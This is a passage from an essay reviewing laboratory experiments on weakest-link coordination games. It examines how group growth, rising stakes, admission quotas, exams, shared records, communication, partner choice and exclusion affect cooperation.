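Choosing 1 guarantees $0.30, so the incumbent should stay at 7 if one or two people join, but not if three or more do. With six newcomers, she has good reason to lower her choice before any of them has done anything wrong, and the other incumbents can work this out too.

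The newcomers face a similar calculation. Someone who joins a group of twelve alone, and thinks each of the eleven incumbents is 99 percent likely to choose 7, sees a 90 percent chance that they all will. If five of the other members are also newcomers, each thought to be 80 percent likely to choose 7, the chance is only 31 percent. If newcomers think this way, 80 percent is too high an estimate for those who arrive in a batch.

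Growing slowly would not help much if newcomers behaved the same way at any pace. If each of six newcomers had an 80 percent chance of choosing 7, the chance that all six did so would be 26 percent, whether they joined together or one at a time. So slow growth has to work by changing what people do. Incumbents have less reason to retreat to lower numbers, each newcomer joins a group whose members are nearly all established, and each success gives the next newcomer a better record to look at.

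Even then, the risks add up with each admission. Growing from two to twelve takes ten admissions, and each needs a success rate of about 93 percent for the group to have an even chance of staying at 7 throughout. A rate of 90 percent would give a 35 percent chance overall, close to Weber's three successes in nine.

### Could rising stakes explain it?

In real organisations, the stakes often rise as the group grows. Two founders may risk a few months' work, while a large firm risks far more. Perhaps slow growth works mainly because people learn to rely on one another while little is at risk, rather than because the group starts small.

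Weber's experiment suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because each player faced the same payoffs in a group of two as in a group of twelve. But Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and Asher found in *One Step at a Time* that rising stakes can also work on their own, in groups of a fixed size.

The experiment took place in 2010 at Renmin University of China with 256 participants, mostly students, in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and chose whether to contribute a set amount, called the stake, to a common project. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone did not, those who had contributed lost their stake. Players learned only whether all four had contributed, and they did not know the stakes in future rounds.

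The three main treatments, with 18 groups each, had different stakes in the first six rounds and the same high stake in the next six. The high stake was 14 points, except in two of the 18 sessions, where it was 12.

| Treatment | Stakes in rounds 1–6 | Groups in which all paid, round 7 | Groups in which all paid, round 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Bang | 14 throughout | 17% | 17% |
| Semi-Gradualism | 2 throughout | 33% | 33% |
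| Gradualism | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 67% | 61% |

In a test that counts each group once over the last six rounds, Gradualism did clearly better than Big Bang (p < 0.01) and probably better than Semi-Gradualism (p = 0.06). The difference between Semi-Gradualism and Big Bang could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

A player who cares only about average earnings should pay if she thinks there is at least a 0.5 chance that the other three will. This threshold is the same whether the stake is 2 or 14, because the possible gain equals the possible loss at each stake. Rising stakes must therefore have worked mainly through what players expected of one another, or through a dislike of large losses.

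In the first round, more than 90 percent of players paid when the stake was 2, compared with about 60 percent when it was 14. A group succeeded only if all four players paid, which made the gap between groups much larger. More than two-thirds of groups succeeded at the low stake, but only 17 percent of the Big Bang groups succeeded at the high one. Groups that failed in one round rarely succeeded in the next, so the low-stake groups kept their early lead.

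Groups that started well often failed when the stakes jumped. About 70 percent of the Semi-Gradualism groups were succeeding before the stake rose from 2 to 14 in round 7. Of the groups that had succeeded in round 6, fewer than half succeeded in round 7. The share of players who paid fell by only about 15 percentage points, but a group failed if even one player didn't pay. In the Gradualism treatment, more than 90 percent of the groups that succeeded in one round also succeeded in the next, even as the stakes rose.

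Ye and colleagues explain this much as Weber does. Success at one level is good evidence about the next level if the step is small, but the evidence weakens as the step gets larger. In a follow-up with 24 participants, the researchers asked players how likely the others were to pay. These estimates rose after successes and closely matched the players' own decisions, although players may have stated beliefs that justified decisions they had already made.

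After round 12, the experimenters shuffled the players into new groups of four and kept the stake high. In the first round with the new groups, 86 percent of players from the Gradualism treatment contributed, compared with 74 percent of the others. The gap had disappeared by the next round. The Gradualism players had joined their new groups optimistic, but their new partners had not shared the experience that made them so.

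Small steps may not help a group in which cooperation has already broken down. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen that used a subsidy to try to revive cooperation in such groups. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it all at once worked better than phasing it in.

The two gradual methods may work well together, but neither experiment combined them. Weber did not vary the stakes, and Ye and colleagues did not test groups larger than four. Their players also had only two options, so nobody could contribute slightly less than the rest. Weber's players could, and some of the declines began when someone did.

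## How should newcomers be admitted?

Weber's newcomers had never played the game before they joined, so they brought no bad habits. But real organisations often recruit from places that work less well. A firm may hire people from a struggling competitor or buy the competitor, and the new people bring habits that made sense at their old firm.

Recruits from a failing group are a harder case. Everyone in the failing group would earn more in the efficient one, so they may all move at once if nothing stops them. They have also learned that high choices lose money, so the efficient group's record has to outweigh their own experience. If the incumbents know where the newcomers come from, they may also lower their own choices before anyone arrives.

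But the effects of a bad history need not last. Choosing 1 is sensible when others choose 1, so it is weak evidence of what a person would do in a group whose members choose higher numbers. Most of the students in van Huyck and colleagues' fixed pairs reached 7 even though they had already seen large groups collapse. A good admission method has to convince recruits that the new group is different, and convince incumbents that the recruits believe it.

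### Quotas and exams

Salmon and Weber tested two such methods, a quota and an exam, in *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups* (2017). They created one efficient group and one inefficient group, then let people move from the inefficient group to the efficient one. In one treatment, anyone could move. In another, a quota limited entry to one person per round, and in a third, entrants had to pass an exam. Two further treatments combined the quota and the exam in different ways.

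*Team Production benefits from a Permanent Fear of Exclusion* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2015) summarizes the experiment as showing that both restrictions preserved efficient coordination, while free entry did not.

Salmon and Weber conclude that the two restrictions work "for different reasons". In a 2011 draft, *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing environments*, they reported that the restrictions affected incumbents more than entrants and that using both together brought no extra gain. Neither finding appears in the abstract of the published article, so both are best treated as provisional.

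The calculation from the previous section suggests how the reasons might differ. Suppose again that a group will have twelve members after the next admission, and that an incumbent thinks each of the other incumbents is 99 percent likely to choose 7. The table shows the chance that all eleven others choose 7, depending on how many people join and how likely she thinks each newcomer is to choose 7.

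| Newcomers at once | 50% trust in each newcomer | 80% trust | 95% trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

She should stay at 7 if the figure is at least 0.5. A quota reduces the number of doubtful people she faces at once, which moves her up the table. An exam moves her to the right if she believes people who pass are more likely to choose 7.

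At 80 percent trust, a quota of one is enough to keep her at 7 without an exam. If an exam raised her trust to 95 percent, the group could take in six people at once without a quota. Using both would raise the chance to 0.86, but she would choose 7 with either one alone, which may be why the draft found no extra gain from combining them. At 50 percent trust, however, she would not choose 7 with even one newcomer, so a quota alone would not be enough. She might well have this little trust in recruits from a badly failing group.

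It is less clear why an exam would change what the entrants do. Most players in these games seem to understand the payoffs and choose low numbers because they doubt one another, and a test of understanding would not remove that doubt. Passing an exam also doesn't commit anyone to choosing a high number. But if the incumbents know that every entrant has passed, they need not worry that an entrant has misunderstood the game, and the entrants may realise this. An exam that worked this way would act largely through the incumbents, as the 2011 draft suggests.

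In a different kind of game, newcomers were more to blame for lower cooperation. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* analysed data from a multiplayer online game in which players could contribute to a shared good. Contributions were lower in groups whose membership changed more. Incumbents cut their contributions slightly when someone joined, but most of the gap came from newcomers, who gave considerably less at first and more the longer they stayed. A newcomer who gives little for a while does limited damage in a public-good game, but in a weakest-link game the same slow start would lower the whole group's minimum, and the incumbents might lower their own choices before the newcomer had time to adjust.

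### What must everyone know?

Weber's growing groups did much better when newcomers had seen the group's past minima. His newcomers had no record of their own for the incumbents to look at. When newcomers come from another group, each side can see the other's record.

*You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* (McCarter and Sheremeta, 2013) tested this with 192 students in groups of four. Effort had the same cost-to-benefit ratio as in Weber's game. After ten rounds, the computer replaced two members of each group with two from another, and the new group played ten more rounds. Each pair therefore saw itself as the established members and the other pair as the newcomers. Group size stayed the same, so growth could not explain any decline.

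The experiment had four conditions, each with 48 players. In the control condition, nobody changed groups. In the other three, players learned nothing about the newcomers' past choices, one pair saw the other pair's record, or both pairs saw each other's records. Each record listed both members' choices and their old group's minimum in every round.

| Condition | Average choice after the change |
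| --- | --- |
| No newcomers | 6.85 |
| Newcomers, neither pair informed | 5.86 |
| Newcomers, one pair informed | 6.13 |
| Newcomers, both pairs informed | 6.38 |

Newcomers clearly did harm when neither pair had information. McCarter and Sheremeta conclude that information helps only when both pairs have it, because choices were significantly higher when both had it than when neither did. This claim is stronger than their results justify. When only one pair was informed, the average choice was about halfway between the averages in the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either. Informing both pairs closed only about half of the gap with the control condition. The main tests also treat each player as a separate observation, although players in the same group influence one another.

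The players also reported less trust in their groups when newcomers arrived. But in groups without a perfect record, they trusted the strangers more than the remaining partner from their old group. They had seen that partner take part in a failure, while the strangers might do better. If recruits from failing groups generally distrust one another, a quota might also help by placing each of them among people who have succeeded rather than among former colleagues.

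Telling a newcomer about the group's record may not be enough if the incumbents don't know that she has seen it. Suppose two newcomers are about to bring a group to twelve members. As before, an incumbent thinks each of the nine other incumbents is 99 percent likely to choose 7. She thinks a newcomer who has seen the record is 95 percent likely to choose 7. For a newcomer who hasn't, she uses 31 percent, the share of players who opened with 7 in the original large groups.

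If she knows that both newcomers have seen the record, she puts the chance that everyone else chooses 7 at 0.82. If she thinks each newcomer has only an even chance of having seen it, she puts the chance that a given newcomer chooses 7 at 0.63, and the chance that everyone else does at 0.36. She should then choose a lower number, even if both newcomers have seen the record and intend to choose 7. A newcomer who expects her to do this should also choose a lower number.

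The record rules out such doubts entirely only if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009), Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher studied this with weakest-link experiments in which each generation of players left advice for the next. They compared private advice, advice that everyone received in writing (almost common knowledge), and written advice that the experimenter also read aloud (common knowledge). Groups coordinated best when the advice was common knowledge.

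Weber's history condition nearly met this standard, because everyone could see that the waiting students were watching. An organisation that briefs each recruit privately might pass on the same facts with much less effect.

### When whole groups join

When two organisations merge, newcomers cannot arrive one at a time. In an experiment by Knez and Camerer (1994), merging two small groups led to the lowest equilibrium in 80 percent of cases. Fehr (2011), in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, tested whether messages between members could prevent this. A later version appeared in 2017 as *Costly communication and learning from failure in organizational coordination*.

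Fehr's experiment involved 204 students in Berlin, who began in groups of three and chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each player earned 200 points if everyone chose 0 and 320 if everyone chose 40, but someone who chose 40 when another player chose 0 earned nothing. A player deciding between 0 and 40 therefore needed to be at least 62.5 percent confident that all the others would choose 40, compared with 50 percent for the equivalent choice in Weber's game.

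After ten rounds, 19 percent of the trios had a minimum of 40 and 35 percent had a minimum of 0. Fehr then ranked the four trios in each session by their latest minimum, and merged the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Everyone learned the other trio's latest minimum, and the groups of six played ten more rounds.

Without messages, members of the weaker trios raised their effort in the first round after the merger to near the stronger trio's record. However, about 20 percent of them did not raise it at all, and another 30 percent raised it by only one step. The incumbents, from the stronger trios, mostly maintained or raised their effort, so they do not seem to have lowered it preemptively. But in a group of six, a few cautious newcomers are enough to hold down the minimum. Effort soon declined, and most groups without messages settled at a low level.

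Some of this decline may be due to the larger group size, since groups of six usually fail even without a merger. McCarter and Sheremeta's results suggest that newcomers can hurt coordination even when the group stays the same size, but Fehr's experiment cannot separate the effect of newcomers from that of group size.

In another condition, every player could send a free message before each round announcing their planned effort. Everyone saw how many people had announced each level, and nobody had to do what they announced. In other groups, players voted on whether to have these messages at a cost of 20 points per person per round, and one randomly chosen member's vote decided.

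| Condition | Average earnings per round, after any fee |
| --- | --- |
| No messages available | 210 |
| Messages available for a fee, not adopted | 220 |
| Free messages | 254 |
| Messages available for a fee, adopted | 281 |

Most groups that could send messages reached the highest effort, whatever their members had experienced before. In the free-message condition, 31 percent of first messages did not match what the sender then did, and most of these overstated the sender's effort. In groups that went on to succeed, the share of truthful messages rose from 69 to 87 percent in the next round. In the other groups, it fell from 66 to 50 percent, and the messages gradually lost their meaning.

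Groups that paid for messages earned more than those that got them free, despite the fee. Choosing to communicate may have made people take the messages more seriously. But a group was more likely to adopt messages if more of its members wanted them, so the groups that paid may have differed from the start. The 34 merged groups were spread over four conditions, so chance could also account for some of the gap.

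Mergers can also fail when everyone is trying hard. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) created small laboratory "firms" whose members had to describe pictures to one another, and paid them more for finishing quickly. With practice, each firm developed a shorthand that was useless to members of other firms. When two firms merged, performance fell. The players had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the members of the other firm rather than their different shorthands.

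In this failure, the newcomers lacked knowledge that the incumbents took for granted. Doubt about other people's effort played little part, so reassurance alone would not have helped. An exam that required newcomers to learn the shorthand might have. Incumbents can also easily mistake this kind of ignorance for laziness or bad faith, and may reduce their own effort in response.

### Who sees the need for precautions?

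People who have only known success may be the least likely to take precautions. About half of the voters in Fehr's experiment wanted to pay for messages. Of those whose effort was below the median at the end of the first part, 69 percent voted to pay, compared with 36 percent of those above it. Players saw the other trio's minimum effort before voting, but this had no detectable effect on their votes. Members of the stronger trios also rated coordination as easier.

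Few players changed their minds about messages even after their merged groups failed. When Fehr gave some of the groups an unexpected chance to vote again, only 28 percent of players in the unsuccessful groups wanted messages. None of these groups adopted them, and all stayed at low effort. Where messages had helped merged groups succeed, members of the stronger trios tended to credit something else, rating the importance of messages at 2.8 out of 5, while their partners from weaker trios rated it at about 4.

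Weber's managers made a similar mistake by growing their groups too quickly at first. A successful group would therefore do well to agree on its admission rules before it feels any need for them. If it can choose when people join, it should admit them one at a time and make sure everyone sees them studying the group's record. An exam becomes more useful when the incumbents doubt even a single recruit, or when recruits have something specific to learn. If a whole group has to join at once, its members and the incumbents should be able to tell one another what they intend to do before anyone acts.

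The evidence for slow entry and shared information is stronger than the evidence for exams because it comes from several experiments with different designs. It is less clear how much a group gains from combining these methods. The 2011 draft's result on quotas and exams suggests that a second safeguard may add little once the first is working, but none of these experiments combined quotas or exams with messages.

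## Does the power to exclude restore efficiency, and must it last?

Quotas, exams and shared records apply before or as a newcomer joins. After that, players in those experiments could do little about a member who chose low numbers except choose low numbers themselves. Several later experiments let players, or a manager, exclude such a member, and this worked better than slow growth had. In two of three groups of 24, twice the size of Weber's largest, every member was choosing 7 by the tenth round. Exclusion helped much less when the excluded member's low effort still hurt everyone else. When one experiment made some members safe from exclusion, those members lowered their effort almost immediately.

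### Choosing partners

Riedl and colleagues used van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs but let players choose whom to play with. In each of 30 rounds, a player picked an effort from 1 to 7 and at the same time marked the members she wanted as partners. Two players became partners for that round only if each had marked the other. Her earnings in points were

earnings = share of the other members who are her partners × (20 × lowest effort among her and her partners − 10 × own effort + 60)

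If everyone links to everyone, the share is 1 and the game is the ordinary weakest-link game. Otherwise, two people in the same group can face different minima. Players knew one another only by letters, but each player kept the same letter throughout, and everyone could look up every member's past choices.

Cutting someone off reduces the share of members a player is linked to, which by itself lowers her earnings. Suppose a player and all but a few of her partners choose 7, and those few all choose the same lower number. The table compares her earnings if she keeps the few with her earnings if she drops them, assuming nobody changes their effort.

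| Partners below 7 | Keeps them, they choose 6 | Keeps them, they choose 4 | Keeps them, they choose 1 | Drops them, group of 8 | Drops them, group of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 | 70 | 10 | 111 | 124 |
| 2 | 110 | 70 | 10 | 93 | 119 |
| 3 | 110 | 70 | 10 | 74 | 113 |
| 4 | 110 | 70 | 10 | 56 | 107 |

In a group of eight, a player gains one point by dropping one partner who chooses 6, but loses 17 by dropping two. If the low partners choose 1, she earns more without them, even if there are six. In the ordinary game, a larger group only adds risk. Here it also reduces the loss from dropping any one person, because each partner in a group of 24 accounts for a smaller share of her earnings.

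However, players choose partners and efforts at the same time, so they can't exclude someone who suddenly drops to an effort of 1 until the next round, after that person has already hurt every partner once.

In theory, partner choice makes the coordination problem worse because it adds a huge number of equilibria, in which a group can split into separate cliques that each settle at their own effort level. To narrow these down, Riedl and colleagues used stochastic stability, a method that finds where a group would spend nearly all its time in the very long run if its members replied to the last round as best they could and occasionally made mistakes. Under this method, everyone links to everyone and chooses 1 for these payoffs, with or without partner choice. The researchers expected the opposite, because they thought players would look further ahead than the next round.

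They were right. The table gives the figures from their 2011 working paper, where "fixed" means a fixed neighbourhood, in which nobody can exclude anyone.

| | 8 players, fixed | 8 players, partner choice | 24 players, fixed | 24 players, partner choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Players choosing 7 in round 1 | 64% | about 60% | 44% | 65% |
| Average effort, all rounds | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
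| Average group minimum, all rounds | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 61% | 88% | 48% | 78% |

Nine of the ten groups of eight with partner choice reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. In the tenth, average effort stayed at 6 or above from round 10 onwards. The fixed groups of eight did better than such groups usually do. Three of the eight groups coordinated on 7 for a long stretch, but four others fell almost to 1. The differences between the partner-choice and fixed groups in average effort (p = 0.001) and average minimum (p = 0.003) are both very unlikely to be due to chance, counting each group as one observation.

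The comparison at 24 players has only three groups of each kind, so it can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.10. But the results hardly overlap. The minimum in the fixed groups was 1 in every round, and by round 13 at least 90 percent of their players were choosing 1 or 2. In the groups with partner choice, at least 98.6 percent of players chose 7 from round 9 until the last round, when a few dropped out.

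Most of the remaining trouble came from one player in a group of 24, who repeatedly lowered their effort. Some members eventually stopped linking to this player for good. This player received about five offers of partnership per round, while the other members received about 21 each. The average minimum of 5.41 includes this player's choices, even though they no longer affected anyone who had cut the link. In a fixed group, the same behaviour would have hurt all 23 of the others.

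The 2016 article by Riedl and colleagues reports an earnings gain of about 50 percent, consistent with the working paper. It also reports that the result held in further treatments that changed the payoffs and what players could see.

### How exclusion changed behaviour

To find out who excluded whom, Riedl and colleagues looked at pairs of partners in the groups of eight. They compared the two players' efforts in one round, checked whether one dropped the other in the next, and looked at what the dropped player did in the round after.

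| A player's effort, compared with a partner's | Chance that the partner drops them | Dropped players who then raise their effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same or higher | 0.6% | 14% |
| Lower, but not the lowest the partner faces | 23.6% | 81% |
| Lower, and the lowest the partner faces | 38.5% | 72% |

Players almost never excluded someone who had tried as hard as they had, and when they did, the excluded player usually kept up the same effort. Most excluded players kept offering to link to the person who had excluded them, so the link could be restored as soon as that person agreed.

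Each partner has a 38.5 percent chance of dropping the lowest player. In a fully linked group of eight, if the seven partners decide independently, the chance that at least one drops that player is about 97 percent. On average, the player would lose between two and three of their seven links, and with them more than a third of their earnings.

This result took surprisingly few exclusions. Over 30 rounds, members of the ten groups dropped a lower-effort partner 126 times, or about 13 times per group.

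In 52 percent of exclusions, the player who dropped someone earned less in the short term than she would have by keeping the link. These players may have hoped to change the other person's behaviour, or may simply have been annoyed. A player who cared only about the next round would have excluded people less often, which may be one reason the theoretical prediction failed.

It is harder to show that exclusion caused the dropped players to raise their effort. Someone who chose 5 and then saw seven others choose 7 had a good reason to move up even without being dropped. The natural comparison is with low-effort players whom nobody dropped, but there were too few of them for a test.

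The same researchers filled this gap with a later experiment, reported in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2021). In it, 108 students played a stag hunt in groups of six for 30 rounds. Each player chose either an efficient or a safe action and used it with every partner. Two partners who both chose the efficient action earned 95 points each, and two who both played safe earned 75. If they chose differently, the efficient player earned 5 and the safe player 90. With these payoffs, the efficient action is the better choice only for a player who expects all five others to choose it too.

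In half of the 18 groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the other half, players chose their partners, and a pair who did not play earned nothing. Both players chose the efficient action in 72 percent of all possible pairings with partner choice, compared with 33 percent without it (p = 0.04). The first-round rates were similar, at 41 percent with partner choice and 33 percent without it.

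Of the players who had chosen the safe action, 51 percent switched to the efficient one after someone dropped them, compared with 16 percent of those whom nobody dropped. This comparison, which the earlier experiment lacked, suggests that exclusion changes behaviour. However, players chose whom to drop, so it was not a randomised test. Taking someone back as a partner made no detectable difference to what that person did next.

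Again, players used exclusion sparingly. Those who chose the efficient action dropped safe players in 23 percent of cases, and those who played safe almost never dropped anyone. Only 7 percent of all possible games went unplayed, most of them early. An efficient player who dropped a safe partner gave up only 5 points, while the partner lost 90.

The benefits of partner choice took time to appear. On a scale where 0 is what everyone earns by playing safe and 1 is what they earn at the efficient equilibrium, groups with partner choice averaged −0.14 in the first ten rounds, about the same as groups without it. In the last ten rounds, groups with partner choice averaged 0.62 and groups without it averaged 0.24. The groups of 24 in the weakest-link experiment had a similar early dip and overtook the fixed groups only in round 6.

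### Is this growth by another name?

Players who could choose their partners mostly didn't copy Weber's method on their own, which would have meant starting with one or two trusted partners and adding more as trust built. In the stag hunt, the average player had more than four of the five possible partners in the first round. In the weakest-link game, 78 percent of pairs linked up immediately in groups of eight, and 88 percent did in groups of 24.

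In the large groups, exclusion was followed by something a little like growth. The groups began near full size, shrank as members dropped low players, and took those players back as they improved. The share of linked pairs fell to 59 percent in round 3, then climbed back to at least 97 percent from round 11 onwards. On Weber's paths, growing from two to twelve took 12 or 13 rounds after the first newcomer joined, and a drop in the minimum was usually permanent. With exclusion, high-effort players could keep choosing 7 together while a low player was out.

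Riedl and colleagues suggest in the working paper that partner choice is more effective than growing groups on a schedule. That is probably right for games like theirs, but their experiment differs from Weber's in more than the method. Weber's players saw only the minimum, so they could not have known whom to exclude. The Maastricht students were also more optimistic from the start. In the fixed groups of eight, 64 percent chose 7 in the first round, about twice the share in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups.

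### Does exclusion punish or protect?

Excluding a low player in these games takes away some of their earnings, and this punishment gives them a reason to improve. In the weakest-link game, it also stops that player's low effort from reducing the others' earnings, so the others can stay at 7. An experiment that separated these effects found that punishment alone was not enough.

In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) put students in Valencia into teams of four. In each round, each player received 50 eurocents and decided how much to contribute to a team project. In the weakest-link version, players kept what they had not contributed and got back twice the team's lowest contribution. The teams played ten rounds, then ten more that they had not expected.

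Some teams had a rule that automatically excluded whoever contributed least. That person received nothing from the project in that round but rejoined in the next. If all four contributed the same amount, nobody was excluded. Unlike under partner choice, the excluded player's contribution still set the return for everyone else.

In other teams, the remaining players also shared the money that the excluded player would have received, which Croson and colleagues call redistribution. The table shows contributions as a percentage of the maximum, with earnings in the last column.

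| Weakest-link teams | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 20 | All rounds | Earnings, share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exclusion (6 teams) | 42% | 21% | 17% | 22% | 52% |
| Exclusion (6 teams) | 62% | 30% | 34% | 44% | 52% |
| Exclusion with redistribution (12 teams) | 54% | 61% | 81% | 77% | 72% |

Exclusion alone raised contributions in the first round (p = 0.008), so the players took the threat seriously, but the effect faded. Average contributions over all rounds were twice as high as without exclusion, though with six teams in each condition this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Earnings did not improve. With redistribution added, contributions were far higher than without exclusion (p < 0.001) and probably higher than with exclusion alone (p = 0.07).

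In the second round, players whom the rule had excluded raised their average contribution from 13 cents to 38, as hoped. But the players who had contributed more cut their average from 37 cents to 27. In a typical team, at least one of them cut far more than that, so the minimum fell sharply.

They had good reason to. Suppose three players contribute 37 cents each, and the fourth contributes 13 and is excluded. Each of the three keeps 13 cents and gets back 26, for a total of 39. The excluded player keeps 37 and gets nothing back. The three earn only 2 cents more than the excluded player, and all four would have earned 50 by contributing nothing. More than three-quarters of the players who escaped exclusion in the first round earned less than 50 cents.

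With redistribution, the high contributors held steady at 31 cents in both rounds. This was only partly due to the bonus, because these teams had also started closer together, with the excluded players contributing about 16 cents. By the payoff formula, these averages give a high contributor about 60 cents, including a bonus of about 10. Without the bonus she would have earned about 50, compared with about 39 in the teams with exclusion alone. About half of the gap in first-round earnings therefore came from the narrower spread of contributions.

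Redistribution also changes the incentives in later rounds. If all four players contribute 20 cents, any one of them can exclude the other three and collect their shares by contributing 21. This means no common contribution between zero and the maximum is stable, and players have an incentive to contribute more, unlike in the ordinary weakest-link game.

When the average contribution set the return, as in an ordinary public-good game, the same exclusion rule raised contributions from 31 to 88 percent of the maximum without any redistribution. In that game a low contributor wastes only their own share, so the others' contributions still earn a return while they wait for that person to improve.

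This also helps explain why exclusion worked in the stag hunt, where dropping a safe player did not save the efficient players any money. If one of five partners plays safe, an efficient player still earns 385 of a possible 475 points, so she can keep playing efficiently without losing much. In the weakest-link game with van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, one partner who chooses 1 cuts an efficient player's earnings from 130 to 10.

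The extra treatments in the 2016 article include the opposite case, protection with little punishment. Riedl and colleagues found that partner choice raised efficiency even when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded player. People may dislike being excluded even when it has no material effect on them, so exclusion could still have worked as a social punishment. But together with the Valencia results, this finding suggests that the main difficulty is keeping high-effort players from giving up. Low-effort players generally raised their effort after others excluded them, but by then there weren't always players still choosing the highest effort.

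### What happens when members become permanent?

In most organisations, the power to exclude weakens with time. Workers who pass probation become hard to dismiss, and members of a club or alliance may become impossible to expel. If a period of good behaviour under threat taught people to trust one another, organisations could then safely remove the threat. Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues tested this idea in Amsterdam by giving a manager the power to replace workers.

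Each team had six workers, who chose efforts from 1 to 9. The lowest effort set the team's output, which was capped at 7. Each worker earned 50 points, plus 20 per unit of output, minus 10 per unit of their own effort, so each earned 120 if everyone chose 7 and 60 if everyone chose 1. The manager also earned 20 points per unit of output but did not choose an effort. She could see each worker's effort, while the workers saw only the output and whom she had fired.

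When firing was possible, three more players waited without work and earned 30 points a round. The manager could replace up to three workers per round at 20 points each, and she recovered that cost if a replacement raised output by one unit for one round. She could not choose which of the waiting players to hire, and returning workers got new identities, so she did not know their records.

The experiment compared three kinds of contract, with six teams for each. The manager could replace workers in any round, only during a worker's first five rounds on the team, or never. The game lasted 30 rounds, but the players knew only that it would last between 25 and 40, which removed the temptation to lower their effort in a known last round.

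The researchers ran all three again with noise, so luck could move a worker's result one or two units above or below the effort chosen. The manager then saw only the results. The table gives the average efforts from the 2015 working paper.

| When the manager can replace a worker | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 1–15, with noise | Rounds 16–30, with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 6.71 | 7.01 | 6.49 | 7.19 |
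| Never | 4.04 | 3.03 | 3.69 | 2.02 |
| During probation only | 5.32 | 3.72 | 5.83 | 3.93 |

A lasting power to replace workers brought the teams to almost full efficiency. In the second half, workers and managers together earned 99.8 percent of the maximum, even after the cost of firing. This figure excludes the three players without work, but three players would have been out of work whatever the manager did. When managers could not fire anyone, the teams declined as large groups normally do.

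The threat of firing was not enough by itself. Every manager with full power and clear information fired at least one worker in the early rounds, but hardly anyone after round 10. When a manager fired someone, the remaining workers raised their effort in the next round. New hires chose about the same effort as the workers already there, so the teams seem to have improved because workers changed their behavior, not because better workers replaced worse ones. Fired workers who came back put in nearly as much effort as their teammates, up from about three-quarters as much before.

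Probation had much weaker effects. Effort in the second half did not differ reliably from effort in teams whose manager could never fire anyone. Workers lowered their effort by an average of 1.1 units in their first round as permanent members, and by 1.8 units with noise. In their 2018 article, Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues report the same pattern and conclude that the fear of exclusion did not build the trust workers needed to cooperate without that fear.

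A permanent worker still loses by slacking if the rest of the team chooses 7. But if she expects the lowest of the others to choose 5, she expects to earn 80 points by choosing 7 and 100 by choosing 5. On probation, giving up those 20 points makes her dismissal less likely. Once she is permanent, she gains nothing by giving them up, so she lowers her choice to 5.

Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues note that managers mostly kept the workers who tried hardest, who were probably the people most worried about losing their jobs. The first workers to become permanent went from above their team's average in the round before to being its weakest link in the round after.

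One such worker is enough to make the manager's remaining power nearly useless. She can still fire the other five, but their effort no longer sets the output. Some managers saw this and lowered their demands on workers still on probation to match the effort of the worst permanent worker. Others replaced good workers just before the end of their fifth round, so that nobody could become permanent. One manager with clear information kept the whole team on probation this way for the entire game.

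### Does exclusion survive mistakes?

Noise makes it harder to use exclusion fairly. A worker's result matched their effort only half the time, and if all six workers in a team chose 7, there was an 82 percent chance that someone's unlucky result would lower output to 6 or 5. Choosing 8 gave workers some protection against this. In a single round of this noisy game, the only equilibrium in which all workers choose the same effort is the one where they all choose 1.

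Even so, when managers kept the power to replace workers, effort was about as high as it had been without noise. Managers allowed for bad luck by typically waiting to fire people until output fell below 5, rather than below 6 as they had without noise. They also went on firing for longer, and fired people in 32 percent of all rounds, compared with 21 percent without noise. Workers responded by aiming higher, and in the second half they chose 8 more than a third of the time. Teams earned 90 percent of what was possible in the second half, and bad luck explains nearly all of the shortfall.

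Noise reduced effort most in teams whose managers could not fire anyone. Average effort in those teams fell to 2.02, the lowest in the experiment, although the difference from the same contract without noise could be due to chance.

All of this depends on someone seeing individual results, even imprecisely. Neither the Amsterdam nor the Maastricht experiments tested groups that knew only their minimum, as Weber's groups did, and had to guess whom to exclude.

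### Could a better probation work?

Five rounds is a short probation. The Amsterdam workers also became permanent at different times, so permanent members often worked alongside people still on probation. A team that had been at 7 for 20 rounds before the threat of exclusion ended for everyone might sustain cooperation better, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

There is some reason to doubt, though, that people would keep choosing 7 once the threat of exclusion was gone. In Weber's best sessions, newcomers had watched people choose 7 when nothing forced them to, and then did the same. Choices made under threat are weaker evidence of what people will do without it, because everyone knows the others may have chosen 7 only to avoid exclusion. Similarly, nearly all of van Huyck and colleagues' students chose 7 while effort was free, but they soon returned to low numbers once it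 had a cost again.

The fact that a group rarely excludes anyone doesn't reveal much about whether it still needs the power to do so, either. In the second half of the Amsterdam experiment, managers with full power and clear information fired almost nobody, and by round 11 in Maastricht, nearly every pair in the groups of 24 had linked up. Riedl and colleagues point out that a real group that never excludes anyone may still depend on the possibility of exclusion. Its members could easily conclude that they no longer need the power, and learn that they do only after giving it up.

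## Do people form large efficient groups on their own?

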